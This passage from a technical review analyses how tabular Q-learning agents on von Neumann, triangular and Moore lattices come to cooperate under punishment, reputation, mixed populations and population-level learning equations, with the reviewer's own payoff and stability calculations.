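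The comparison is neat because it disturbs the pattern without changing the payoffs or the learning rule. The location of the second threshold is less certain, because Li and colleagues infer it from where the odd and even curves cross, and their theory covers only the first threshold. They call both rises abrupt, but their analysis of the first suggests a steep, continuous change.

### Larger groups

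All these lattice experiments with tabular learners use groups of five, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat them on triangular or Moore lattices. The outcome would depend on whether the comparison fixes r or r̂. In the focal version, with r fixed at 3.5, the equivalent dilemma strength b rises from 0.12 on the von Neumann lattice to 0.20 on the triangular and 0.24 on the Moore. With r̂ fixed at 0.7, b falls to 0.08 on the triangular lattice and 0.06 on the Moore.

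Li and colleagues' formula for the first threshold can be written for any group size as

r̂₁ ≈ 1/(1 + γ(1 − ε/2)^(G−1)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the predicted ratio of r to group size barely changes, from 0.531 for groups of five to 0.536 for groups of nine. The corresponding r is about 2.7 on the von Neumann lattice, 3.7 on the triangular and 4.8 on the Moore. These predictions assume that two members of a larger group settle into taking turns as easily as two members of a small one. That is doubtful, because every additional member can disrupt the turn-taking and adds two rows to the Q-table.

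Geng and colleagues (2026) varied group size on hypergraphs, but in a game whose payoffs depend on the condition of a shared environment. Each defection makes deterioration more likely, and recovery requires the whole group to cooperate. Group size was critical to whether cooperation was stable. Size has special importance under this recovery rule because a single exploring member can block recovery, so the result does not carry over to the ordinary public goods game. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024) used neural networks instead of Q-tables and had no lattice. Cooperation rose with group size to about 50% because the Q-values of the two actions became too close for the networks to tell apart.

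## Punishment, reputation and mixed populations

Plain Q-learners form no obvious clusters in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. When cooperators can punish, or when reputation makes agents value their neighbours' payoffs, learners form compact clusters that grow at their edges until they fill most of the lattice. Some other mechanisms raise cooperation without producing clusters.

### Punishing defectors

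Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on the von Neumann lattice in the strong prisoner's dilemma, with b = 0.1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. In each round, a cooperator punishes all its defecting neighbours with probability ρ, which is 0.2 in most runs. The rewards are then:

- a defector gets its game payoff minus p for each neighbour that punishes it;
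- a punishing cooperator gets its game payoff minus c for each defecting neighbour.

An agent's state is the number of cooperators among itself and its four neighbours, so it has six states and twelve table entries.

Even without punishment, about 47% of these agents cooperate. Only 29% cooperated in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, which used the same b and learning parameters but kept the agent's own action separate from the neighbours' count in the state. Merging the two into one count probably inflates cooperation, because an agent that cooperates moves itself one row up the Q-table, and the higher rows get their high values mostly from rounds in which more neighbours cooperated.

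Cooperation rises smoothly with p when punishers give up little payoff (low c), but jumps when they give up a lot. At c = 0.4, the population collapsed into defection for p up to 0.62, but from 0.63 cooperation recovered after an initial fall and reached a high level. At p = 1, the cooperation level also depended on whether c was rising or falling (hysteresis), and at c = 0.525 identical settings led to either collapse or high cooperation. Punishment with a high c and a small penalty was worse than no punishment, since agents defected to avoid the payoff loss from punishing.

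Much of this follows from the immediate payoffs. For an agent with n cooperating neighbours, cooperating instead of defecting changes its expected reward by

ρ[pn − c(4 − n)] − B,

where B is b if agents average their game payoffs over the neighbours and 4b if they sum them. Zhao and colleagues do not state which they use. Each cooperating neighbour is a possible punisher, and each defecting neighbour is a possible expense. At p = 1 and c = 0.5, cooperating pays from two cooperating neighbours upwards if agents average, and from three if they sum. Either way, the best reply is now to cooperate among cooperators and defect among defectors. Both outcomes reinforce themselves, which explains the jumps and the hysteresis.

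With averaging and c = 0.4, the calculated threshold at which two cooperating neighbours become enough is p = 0.65, close to the simulated 0.63. The agreement may be partly luck, because at p = 1 the same calculation gives an upper limit of c = 0.75, yet some runs collapsed at c = 0.525. A run that starts from disorder must first form a cluster by chance, and it can fail to do so even where a cluster would grow.

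### How the edge of a cluster moves

Zhao and colleagues averaged the learners' preferences in a run that ended in cooperation. By the end, agents preferred to cooperate when there were at least two cooperators among themselves and their neighbours, and to defect otherwise. A cooperator therefore needs one cooperating neighbour to continue, and a defector needs two to switch.

At a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, this rule works as follows:

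1. A cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and stays as it is. The defector facing it has one and also stays.
2. If the edge cooperator defects for a round while exploring, it still sees three cooperators and returns. The dent heals.
3. If the defector facing it cooperates while exploring, it now counts two cooperators, itself and the one behind it, and continues.
4. The defectors on either side of this new cooperator now each touch two cooperators, so they switch too. Their neighbours follow, and the whole row fills.

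Exploration therefore pushes the edge outwards. On a jagged edge, defectors in the notches already touch two cooperators, so they switch to cooperating without exploration, which straightens the edge. When Zhao and colleagues started a run with a disc of cooperators among defectors, at p = 1 and c = 0.5, the disc stayed compact, developed straight sides and kept expanding.

However, the averaged rule makes growth far too fast. Along an edge of 40 sites, some defector tries cooperation about once every five rounds, and the new row would fill within 40 more rounds. A disc would cover the lattice in a few thousand rounds, whereas the snapshots extend to 40 million. Growth is probably slower because the defectors ahead of the edge have not learned the rule yet. Early in a run, the average preference was for defection in all six states. An agent revises its preference for a state only when it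 is in that state and happens to explore, so the edge probably advances only as fast as these agents relearn.

Cooperation collapsed abruptly as b increased, and the collapse came at a smaller b when punishing cost more. Raising ρ generally increased cooperation. Zhao and colleagues kept α, γ and ε fixed, so it is unknown how fast agents could learn, or how often they could explore, before the clusters broke up.

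### Reputation in the reward

In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, agents on the von Neumann lattice observe only their own last action and play the weak prisoner's dilemma. Each has a reputation between 0 and 100, which rises by 1 when it cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects. The reward is

(1 − β) × (game payoff)/(4T) + β × (reputation)/100,

where β is the weight on reputation. Dividing by 4T, the highest possible payoff, puts both parts on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, cooperation increased with β for every temptation tested.

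The reputation score gives these agents a consequence that their state leaves out, because it reflects many earlier rounds. Suppose an agent has four cooperating neighbours. If it always defects, its reputation is 0 and it earns 1 − β per round. If it always cooperates, it earns (1 − β)/T + β. The second habit pays more when

β > (T − 1)/(2T − 1),

which is 0.05 at T = 1.05, 0.25 at T = 1.5 and never more than 1/3. With fewer cooperating neighbours, the limit is lower still.

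By contrast, an agent with full reputation can gain from a single defection. It loses one reputation point for one round, which lowers its reward by 0.01β, and gains up to (1 − β)(1 − 1/T). At β = 0.5 and T = 1.05, the loss is 0.005 and the gain is up to 0.024. Agents must therefore learn the value of repeating an action, and not only of taking it once. This fits the finding that a larger γ strengthens the effect of reputation and a larger α weakens it.

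The effect disappears when α is extremely small or γ is very close to 1. The paper attributes the first case to reputation spreading too slowly between neighbours, and the second to distant expectations hiding reputation's immediate advantage. Slow learning is a simpler explanation for both. With α = 0.1, an error in a Q-table entry halves in about 140 rounds at γ = 0.95 and in about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. The snapshots illustrating these failures use exactly α = 0, where agents learn nothing, and γ = 1. At γ = 1, the entry in use grows by α times the reward in every round without limit, so an action that gains an early lead tends to keep it.

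The snapshots show cooperators forming larger clusters as β rises, with rougher edges than clusters of imitators have. The paper attributes the rise in cooperation to these clusters and to network reciprocity. That explanation is doubtful at large β. At β = 1 the game no longer affects the reward, so an agent's neighbours have no effect on what it learns, yet the cooperative area expands most there. Above β = 1/3, steady cooperation yields a higher reward than steady defection whatever the neighbours do, so cooperators don't need clusters to protect them.

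### Reputation that produces a chessboard

*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (April 2026) uses a similar reward, with weight θ on reputation, and the same two states. It adds two mechanisms. Agents with a lower reputation than their neighbours explore more, and reputation changes by δ instead of 1 when a low-reputation agent cooperates or a high-reputation agent defects. Each mechanism raised cooperation, and together they raised it further. This held even when reputation affected exploration but not the reward.

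The spatial pattern depends on θ. At T = 1.5 and δ = 3, cooperators survived only in small clusters at θ = 0.1, formed a chessboard-like pattern with defectors at θ = 0.6, and nearly filled the lattice at θ = 0.9. In the chessboard-like pattern, about 60% of agents cooperated, and 97% of a cooperator's neighbours were defectors.

The paper explains this by comparing the rewards of the two actions in a single round. Cooperating is better when the number of cooperating neighbours is below

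n* = [θ/(1 − θ)] × 4T(δ + 1)/[100(T − 1)].

At θ = 0.6, n* is 0.72, so an agent does better to cooperate when all its neighbours defect and to defect when at least one cooperates. This is a form of snowdrift game. At θ = 0.9, n* is 4.32, and cooperating is always better.

The formula does not account for the third case. At θ = 0.1, n* is 0.05, which also satisfies the paper's condition for alternation, yet most agents defected. One reason may be that the incentive to cooperate was too small. Cooperating among four defectors gains an agent 0.144 per round at θ = 0.6 but only 0.024 at θ = 0.1. With α = 0.8, as here, noise from neighbours' exploration can easily hide such a small difference.

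### Reputation as a weight on the neighbours' payoffs

In *Emergence of cooperation* (August 2026), reputation never enters the reward directly. It determines how much an agent values its neighbours' payoffs. If w is the average reputation of the four neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

(1 − w) × (own payoff) + w × (neighbours' average payoff).

An agent's reputation rises by a fixed step when it cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects. The game, the state and the learning parameters are the same as in the punishment model.

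Almost all agents cooperated for b up to 0.42. Near b = 0.47, runs with the same settings ended in either full defection or about 80% cooperation. In the runs that ended in cooperation, defection spread first, but a few clusters of cooperators survived, then grew and merged over tens of millions of rounds. Some agents never settled and kept a middling reputation, as Xie and Szolnoki also saw in the public goods game.

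The Q-tables resemble those under punishment. In a cooperative run at b = 0.45, agents on average preferred cooperation when they counted two or more cooperators, themselves included. In a run at the same b where cooperation failed, nearly all agents preferred defection at counts of zero to two. Their preferences at counts of three to five were split about evenly, because those states had become so rare that their Q-values were still the random starting ones.

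The payoff calculation for the edge is short. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses b itself and raises each neighbour's average payoff by (1 + b)/4. Its reward therefore changes by

−(1 − w)b + w(1 + b)/4,

which is positive when w > 4b/(1 + 5b). Once steady cooperators have reached a reputation of 1 and steady defectors 0, w is simply the share of neighbours that cooperate. For b between 1/11 and 1/3, two cooperating neighbours are enough, so bumps spread along an edge as they do under punishment. Above 1/3, an agent needs three. A cooperator at the corner of a rectangular cluster has only two and would earn more by defecting, so clusters should wear away from their corners. In the simulations they still grew at b = 0.47. Foresight, which this calculation leaves out, probably makes up the difference.

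### Counting pairs instead of agents

*Emergence of cooperation* also models these dynamics theoretically, using a pair approximation. It tracks the shares of neighbouring pairs that are CC, CD and DD, which add up to 1, because the share of cooperators alone does not show how they are arranged.

The theory works in these steps:

1. The pair shares give the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, 2CC/(2CC + CD), and the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates, CD/(CD + 2DD).
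2. Assuming that the four neighbours are independent once the agent's own action is known, the number of cooperators among them follows a binomial distribution.
3. For each number, the payoff calculation above gives the advantage or disadvantage of cooperating. A smooth S-shaped function turns it into a probability of cooperating, with exploration added.
4. When a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours switches to defection, its n CC pairs become CD pairs and its 4 − n CD pairs become DD pairs. A switch to cooperation does the reverse. Adding up all possible switches gives three equations for how the pair shares change.

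Suppose half the agents cooperate. If they are scattered at random, 25% of neighbouring pairs are CC, 50% are CD and 25% are DD, and 31% of cooperators have at least three cooperating neighbours. Clustering that changes these pair shares to 45%, 10% and 45% raises the proportion to 95%. At b = 0.45, an agent needs at least three cooperating neighbours to gain by continuing to cooperate, so most cooperators gain if they are clustered but not if they are scattered.

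The equations reproduce the jump and the hysteresis when solved from different starting points, and they place the transition near the simulated b ≈ 0.45. This value deserves less weight than the shape of the curve, because the steepness of the S-shaped function is a free parameter, set to 25. The theory also assumes that Q-values adjust at once to their surroundings, so it leaves out α and γ, although the simulations produced cooperation only at small α and large γ. The independence assumption is easiest to defend on the von Neumann lattice, which has no triangles of mutual neighbours. On the triangular and Moore lattices, the theory would have to track triangles as well.

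### Tit-for-tat players among the learners

*Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* changes some of the agents rather than the reward. The agents play the strong prisoner's dilemma with b = 0.1. A share ω of them use a version of tit-for-tat, repeating the last action of one of their four neighbours, chosen at random. The rest are Q-learners that observe their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours.

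When all agents are Q-learners, 29% cooperate. When all play tit-for-tat, cooperation stays near its starting level of about 50%, because copying favours neither action. With half of each, 86% cooperate, and nearly everyone does when the share of tit-for-tat players, ω, exceeds 0.8. A very small number of learners is enough to bring a tit-for-tat population to full cooperation. If agents instead choose their rule afresh in each round, ω = 0.25 produces almost full cooperation, though with large swings, because learners keep rediscovering that defection brings higher payoffs for a while.

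Learners needed two tit-for-tat neighbours to prefer cooperation in every state, and one was a borderline case, because tit-for-tat agents choose at random whom to copy. Each copies a given learner only a quarter of the time, so one such neighbour is equivalent to 1/16 of the neighbourhood, or 6%, and two are equivalent to 12.5%. The share needed at b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 is about 10%.

This calculation extends to other neighbourhoods. With k neighbours, each tit-for-tat player copies a given neighbour with probability 1/k, so the number an agent needs grows with the square of k:

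| Neighbourhood | Tit-for-tat neighbours needed | Share of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Triangular | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Moore | 7 of 8 | 88% |

These numbers are upper estimates because they leave out the later rounds in which other tit-for-tat players pass the action on. Even so, reciprocators appear to lose much of their influence on learners as neighbourhoods grow.

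The snapshot at ω = 0.5 shows no obvious clusters, and the paper concludes that network reciprocity cannot explain the cooperation. The conclusion is reasonable, but the snapshot is weak evidence for it. When 86% of agents cooperate, nearly all cooperators belong to one connected group, so only the defectors could form visible clusters. The better evidence is that learners' preferences depend on how many tit-for-tat neighbours they have.

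### Players with a fixed threshold

A different mixture does produce growing clusters. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines Q-learning with a fixed rule, under which an agent cooperates if at least ξ of its four neighbours cooperated and otherwise defects. The learners have the same six-state table as in the punishment model.

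Without learning, the rule's effect follows from the geometry of a cluster. At ξ = 3, a cooperator on a straight edge has the three cooperating neighbours it needs, but one at a corner has only two and defects. Every rectangular cluster therefore shrinks from its corners, and a random start ends in full defection. At ξ = 2, cooperators at corners keep cooperating, defectors in notches switch to cooperation, and a random start ends in full cooperation.

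Q-learning can sustain cooperation alongside the ξ = 3 rule if agents do not follow the rule too often. When each agent followed it in 30% of rounds and its Q-table in the others, clusters of cooperators formed and took over the lattice. When the rule's share of rounds reached about 33%, the cooperation level dropped abruptly from 0.75 to 0.25, and at about 41% it dropped to almost zero. A cooperator at the corner of a cluster counts three cooperators including itself. In that state, the Q-tables on average favoured cooperation at 30% and defection at 40%. The tables therefore tend to keep corner agents cooperating at 30%, while at 40% neither the tables nor the rule does. These averages cannot explain how clusters grow, because a defector would need three cooperating neighbours to join. Growth must depend on agents whose tables favour cooperation more than the average does.

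The effect was weaker when each agent kept the same rule for the whole run. Cooperation then peaked when about 30% of agents followed the ξ = 3 rule and declined gradually above that share. Mixing did not help in either version once b exceeded about 0.18.

Near the first drop, patches of defectors inside the cooperative area repeatedly grew and shrank, because agents on the border kept switching between cooperation and defection while those on either side did not. The swings in the cooperation level nearly vanished on a 300 by 300 lattice, where the fluctuations of many patches average out, but the drop stayed in the same place.

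### One neighbourhood in every case

| Addition | What it changes | What learners observe | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment (Zhao and colleagues) | Payoffs | Cooperators among self and neighbours | Compact, growing clusters |
| Reputation in the reward (*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*) | Reward | Own last action | Loose clusters |
| Reputation and exploration (*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*) | Reward and exploration rate | Own last action | Chessboard or near-full cooperation |
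| Reputation as a weight (*Emergence of cooperation*) | Reward, through neighbours' payoffs | Cooperators among self and neighbours | Compact, growing clusters |
| Tit-for-tat players (*Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*) | Some agents' rule | Own last action and cooperating neighbours | No obvious clusters |
| Threshold rule (Zhao and colleagues) | Some agents' rule, or every agent's in some rounds | Cooperators among self and neighbours | Growing clusters if agents alternate between rules |

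The reputation papers emphasise that they leave the payoff matrix unchanged, and *Emergence of cooperation* describes reputation as information. This distinction hardly matters to a Q-learner, which learns only from its reward and its state. Reputation is not part of the state in any of these models, so no agent can decide to cooperate only with reputable neighbours. The three designs with compact, growing clusters all use a state that counts cooperators, which lets an agent at the edge of a cluster act differently from one deep among defectors.

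All six studies used the von Neumann lattice only. Ku and colleagues did vary the number of neighbours, but for plain learners. Whether clusters of learners would also grow on the other two lattices is therefore a matter of calculation, and the geometry of a straight edge is a good place to start:

| Lattice | Cooperators next to a defector at the edge | The same, beside a bump | Cooperators next to an edge cooperator |
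|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Triangular | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Moore | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

If agents on every lattice switched to cooperation once two neighbours cooperated, the edges of cooperating clusters would advance on the triangular and Moore lattices without any exploration. If they instead switched once half their neighbours cooperated, edges on all three lattices would stay still except where bumps spread along them.

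The payoffs of *Emergence of cooperation* point to something closer to the second case, with a penalty for larger neighbourhoods. With k neighbours, an agent's cooperation raises each neighbour's average payoff by only (1 + b)/k. In a single round, cooperating with half the neighbours cooperating then pays only if

b < 1/(k − 1),

or 0.33 on the von Neumann lattice, 0.20 on the triangular and 0.14 on the Moore. Since the simulated clusters on the von Neumann lattice grew well beyond 0.33, the other two limits are probably too low as well. The order is easier to test: if the calculation is right, reputation should support clusters over the widest range of b on the von Neumann lattice and the narrowest on the Moore, the reverse of the usual order under imitation.

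## Equations for populations of learners on regular graphs

The calculations so far started from something already known, such as a finished pattern (Ding and colleagues' stability conditions) or preferences taken from simulations (Ku and colleagues' non-spatial model). Other theoretical work starts from the learning rule and derives equations for the Q-values of a whole population. It usually assumes a regular graph, in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, k. Regular graphs include the von Neumann, triangular and Moore lattices, with k = 4, 6 and 8, and random networks in which every agent has exactly k links.

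### From one agent to the whole population

The first such equations for regular graphs came from Chu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*. Their agents are simpler than those of most lattice studies. They have no state and no discount factor, so each keeps only one value per action. After an action that earns an average payoff r per neighbour, its value Q becomes (1 − α)Q + αr. Agents choose by Boltzmann exploration, cooperating with probability

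e^(Q(C)/λ) / (e^(Q(C)/λ) + e^(Q(D)/λ)).

The temperature λ sets the amount of exploration. Agents with a very high λ choose between the two actions almost at random, and agents with λ close to 0 almost always take the action with the higher value. Some papers write T for λ and others use its inverse, β.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Let x be the average probability of cooperation in the population. The theory assumes that each of an agent's k neighbours cooperates independently with probability x. With k = 4 and x = 0.4, the chance that exactly two cooperate is 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.3456.
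2. Each possible number of cooperating neighbours gives a payoff, and therefore a change in the value of the chosen action. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and α = 0.4, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 0.75. If its value for defecting was 0.5, it rises by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.
3. Each agent is a point in a plane with Q(C) on one axis and Q(D) on the other. The density of points, p, changes as agents enter and leave each small region of the plane.
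4. The new density gives a new average x, which goes back into the first step.

With x_C and x_D for an agent's probabilities of choosing each action, and v_C and v_D for the average changes from the second step, the density follows

∂p/∂t = − ∂(p x_C v_C)/∂Q(C) − ∂(p x_D v_D)/∂Q(D).

In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Hua and Liu (2026) derive an equation of the same form but replace each agent's own choice probabilities with the population averages. Chu and colleagues print v outside the derivatives. Taken literally, their equation would not keep the number of agents constant.

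### How well the equations match simulations

Chu and colleagues simulated 100 agents with α = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, all starting with values of zero, and averaged 100 runs. They used three games:

- the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5;
- a hawk-dove game with R = 1, S = 0, T = 2 and P = −1, which has the same payoff order as the snowdrift game;
- a common-interest game, in which players earn something only if they choose the same action.

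With four neighbours, the predicted averages were close to the simulated ones in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the predicted spread of Q-values across the population also matched the simulations.

For the prisoner's dilemma, they then varied T from 1 to 2 with 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 99 neighbours, on both lattices and random regular graphs. Cooperation fell as T rose. With very many neighbours, the population settles where x = 1/(1 + e^(2(T − 1)x)), which gives 0.50 at T = 1, 0.40 at T = 1.5 and 0.34 at T = 2. Agents with fewer neighbours cooperated somewhat more, but the difference was negligible at low T.

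That difference bears on Ku and colleagues' finding that cooperation declines in large neighbourhoods. Steadier rewards can explain the decline. Diluted reciprocity and an overloaded Q-table cannot, because agents without a state cannot reciprocate and their tables do not grow with k. At T = 1.5 and x = 0.4, defecting earns 0.2 more than cooperating on average. An agent's value for defecting varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 with four neighbours and 0.13 with eight. Bad luck therefore makes defecting look worse than it is more often when agents have few neighbours.

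It is less clear how the equation reproduces the effect. Payoffs add up over neighbours, so averaging over all configurations leaves only x, and k cancels. Wang and colleagues point this out for their own model. Chu and colleagues' theoretical curves still differ with k, probably because of how the equation was solved numerically. If the numerical method moves the agents in each configuration by a separate finite step, the values spread out more when k is small.

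For each k, the same theoretical curve fitted both the lattice and the random graph, so shared neighbours made little difference at these settings. But the settings made the test easy. Suppose the hawk-dove players on the black squares of a von Neumann lattice play dove with probability x₁ and those on the white squares with probability x₂. If the values settle at their averages, each probability is 1/(1 + e^((2x − 1)/λ)), where x is the other probability. The two can differ only if λ is below 0.5, and the simulations used exactly 0.5. No lasting checkerboard could form, so the simulations could not show whether a theory that ignores positions would miss one.

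### Irregular and clustered networks

*A formal model for multiagent Q-learning on graphs* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to random and scale-free networks, where the number of neighbours varies. Its predictions remained accurate across several games and starting conditions. Differences in behaviour between these networks and regular graphs with the same average degree came largely from agents with few links. This fits the noise-based explanation, since these agents have the most erratic rewards. A full lattice with joined edges has no such agents, but the gaps in Mangold and colleagues' lattices create many.

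Wang and colleagues added a shared resource that changes the payoffs and depends on how many agents cooperate. They tested their equations on four kinds of network with an average of four neighbours per agent. The predictions were visibly worse on random geometric graphs, which link agents that are close together in space. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because their equations leave out local correlations. In all four kinds of network, the errors were larger with 4 neighbours than with 10 or 16, though still only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Triangular and Moore lattices have few neighbours per agent and many triangles, so they should be among the harder cases for such equations.

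### Following pairs of neighbours

One way to include local correlations is to track linked pairs of agents, as the pair approximation in *Emergence of cooperation* does. Chu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Stochastic Games* for agents that all play one another. They tracked pairs because the game on each link could change with the two players' actions, so two agents taking the same action could earn different rewards.

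Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, extended the method to lattices and added discounting and a Q-table with a row for each state. States belong to links rather than agents, so an agent can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another in the same round if the two links are in different states.

The equations track the share of links that are in state s and join agents with Q-tables Q and Q′. This share depends on the neighbours' other neighbours, and so on. Geng and colleagues close the equations by assuming that a neighbour's other neighbours are distributed like its direct neighbours, regardless of the first agent. Link states change at a rate that does not depend on the learning rate α, while average Q-values change in proportion to α and random fluctuations in proportion to α². When α is small,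 the states therefore settle before the Q-values have moved much, and the population follows a predictable path.

They tested the equations in simulations of 100 agents on a regular lattice, using α = 0.001, γ = 0.8 and λ = 1. Cooperating cost 0.5 and gave the other player 5 in a prosperous state or 1.2 in a degraded one. After mutual cooperation the link was prosperous with probability 0.8, and after any defection with probability 0.3. The simulations closely matched the equations, and agents came to cooperate fully in both states. When cooperating gave the other player 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge.

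On random regular graphs, agents with more neighbours learned faster because each round gave them more samples. Geng and colleagues compare this to learning from a larger batch of data. They do not report the decline in cooperation that Ku and colleagues found, probably because defection in their model damages only the links on which it happens, so extra neighbours do not weaken its consequences.

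The separation of speeds held for α below 0.001, whereas Ding and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.9. *Emergence of cooperation* makes the opposite assumption, that Q-values adjust at once, and justifies it with a small α, although a small α makes them adjust slowly.

Tracking pairs also adds little in an ordinary snowdrift game, where links have only one state. In Geng and colleagues' equations, two linked agents whose Q-tables start out independent stay independent, so the equations reduce to a population average and cannot produce a checkerboard from a random start.

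### When learning settles on one equilibrium

A second line of work asks how much exploration guarantees that learning converges. It uses a smooth version of Q-learning that describes strategies directly. With two actions, let x be an agent's probability of cooperating and u = ln(x/(1 − x)). The equation is then

du/dt = (advantage of cooperating) − λu,

where the advantage is the difference between the two actions' payoffs, summed over the neighbours. Payoffs push the agent towards the better action, and exploration pulls it back towards a coin toss. The process rests at a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent's probabilities are the Boltzmann response to those of its neighbours.

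Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, prove that if every link carries the same game, learning reaches a single equilibrium from any start when

λ > ½ σ‖G‖.

For a symmetric game with payoff matrix A, σ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ. ‖G‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, whose entries are 1 for linked pairs of agents and 0 otherwise. On a regular graph, ‖G‖ equals k, the number of neighbours each agent has. The number of agents does not appear. In their experiments, the exploration needed rose in proportion to the number of agents when every agent was linked to every other, but stayed constant on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours.

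For the snowdrift game, A + Aᵀ has rows (2, 2) and (2, 0) for any b, so σ = 1 + √5. For the strong prisoner's dilemma, the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 0), so σ = 1 + √2. The next two columns of the table give the resulting thresholds. The last column comes from a separate calculation for the snowdrift game, explained below.

| Lattice | Convergence guaranteed above λ: snowdrift | Convergence guaranteed above λ: prisoner's dilemma | No snowdrift pattern possible above λ |
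|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann (k = 4) | 6.5 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Triangular (k = 6) | 9.7 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| Moore (k = 8) | 12.9 | 9.7 | 1 |

The values in the table rise with k because they apply to payoffs summed over neighbours. If agents average their payoffs instead, as in Ding and colleagues' model, every entry must be divided by k, and the guarantee becomes 1.6 for the snowdrift game and 1.2 for the prisoner's dilemma on all three lattices.

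Such exploration is close to random play. On the von Neumann lattice with b = 0.4 and λ = 6.5, an agent with four defecting neighbours would choose its best reply, cooperation, only 59% of the time.

A unique equilibrium also rules out patterns. All sites of a lattice are equivalent, so shifting any equilibrium by one site gives another equilibrium. If there is only one, the shift leaves it unchanged, so every agent cooperates with the same probability. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only where checkerboards and stripes cannot exist.

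The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for the snowdrift game the true limit is easy to calculate. The advantage of cooperating is k(1 − b) minus the sum of the neighbours' probabilities of cooperating. Starting from a population in which everyone cooperates with probability x, a small alternating deviation grows if

λ < x(1 − x)|μ|,

where μ is the most negative eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. It measures how far neighbours can deviate in opposite directions. On the von Neumann lattice μ is −4, and the deviation that reaches it is a checkerboard. On the triangular lattice it is −3, with a pattern that repeats every three sites, and on the Moore lattice −4, with alternating rows. These match the patterns that Ding and colleagues found near b = 0.5.

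Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, no pattern is possible above λ = |μ|/4. The last column of the table lists this limit for each lattice. With averaged payoffs, it is 0.25 on the von Neumann lattice and 0.125 on the other two, so the checkerboard can persist up to twice the temperature that the patterns on the frustrated lattices can. This result is for smooth learners without states, but it agrees with Ding and colleagues' simulations, where the checkerboard was also more robust.

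### Exploration on random networks

Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, studied randomly drawn competitive games on regular networks. The boundary between stable and unstable learning also depended on the number of neighbours and not on the total number of agents. Their calculation is exact only for games with infinitely many actions, whereas a social dilemma has two.

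*Convergence and Connectivity* covers networks that link each pair of N agents with the same probability q, so an agent has d = q(N − 1) neighbours on average. The largest eigenvalue of such a network is random, but with probability at least 1 − δ it does not exceed

d + √(2d(1 − q) ln(2N/δ)) + ⅔ ln(2N/δ).

With d = 8 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 26 for 200 agents and 31 for 10,000, so fifty times as many agents raise it by only a fifth. Both values are more than three times the exact value of 8 for a Moore lattice, partly because some agents on a random network have many more links than average and partly because the bound is loose.

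The paper's simulations used games with more complicated incentives than the social dilemmas here, including a variant of rock-paper-scissors. In that game, more than 150 agents converged at temperatures below 2 when q = 0.05, but as few as 25 agents could fail to converge when q = 0.75. In networks made up of communities, the communities with fewer internal links settled at lower exploration rates.

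### Positions, shared neighbours and states

A population equation records how many agents hold each pair of Q-values but not where they are. In a checkerboard with b = 0.4 on the von Neumann lattice, a cooperator earns 0.6 per neighbour and a defector 1.4. An equation that gives every agent the population's average neighbourhood instead assigns them 0.8 and 0.7. Cooperation then has the higher payoff, so with little exploration the predicted cooperation level rises towards 0.6, while the checkerboard stays at 0.5. At b = 0.9 the same equation predicts about 0.1. It cannot represent a domain wall at all, because a wall is defined by where agents are.

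These equations are the same for all lattices of a given degree, even if their neighbourhoods overlap differently. The von Neumann and kagome lattices both have four neighbours per agent, so the convergence theorem gives both a threshold of 6.5 in the snowdrift game. But μ is −2 on the kagome lattice, where adjacent agents share a neighbour, so patterns are impossible there above λ = 0.5, compared with 1 on the von Neumann lattice. The pair equations of Geng and colleagues have the same limitation, since their way of cutting the chain ignores triangles.

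None of these models gives agents a state that counts cooperating neighbours. Hussain and colleagues and *Convergence and Connectivity* both leave states to later work, and the states in Geng and colleagues' model describe single links. Adding neighbour counts would make the equations much harder to solve. Ding and colleagues' agents have twenty Q-table entries on the von Neumann lattice, so the density would be defined over twenty dimensions instead of two. A grid with only ten points along each dimension would have 10²⁰ points.

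The smooth equation also differs from ordinary Q-learning. The discount factor drops out of it. Goll and colleagues explain that its standard derivation assumes agents update the values of all their actions in every round, whereas a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it took. The equation instead describes variants in which agents make larger updates for rarely chosen actions or learn from large batches of rounds. It therefore cannot reproduce the cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza trace to unequal update rates. The density equations of Chu and colleagues keep the rule that agents update only the chosen action's value.

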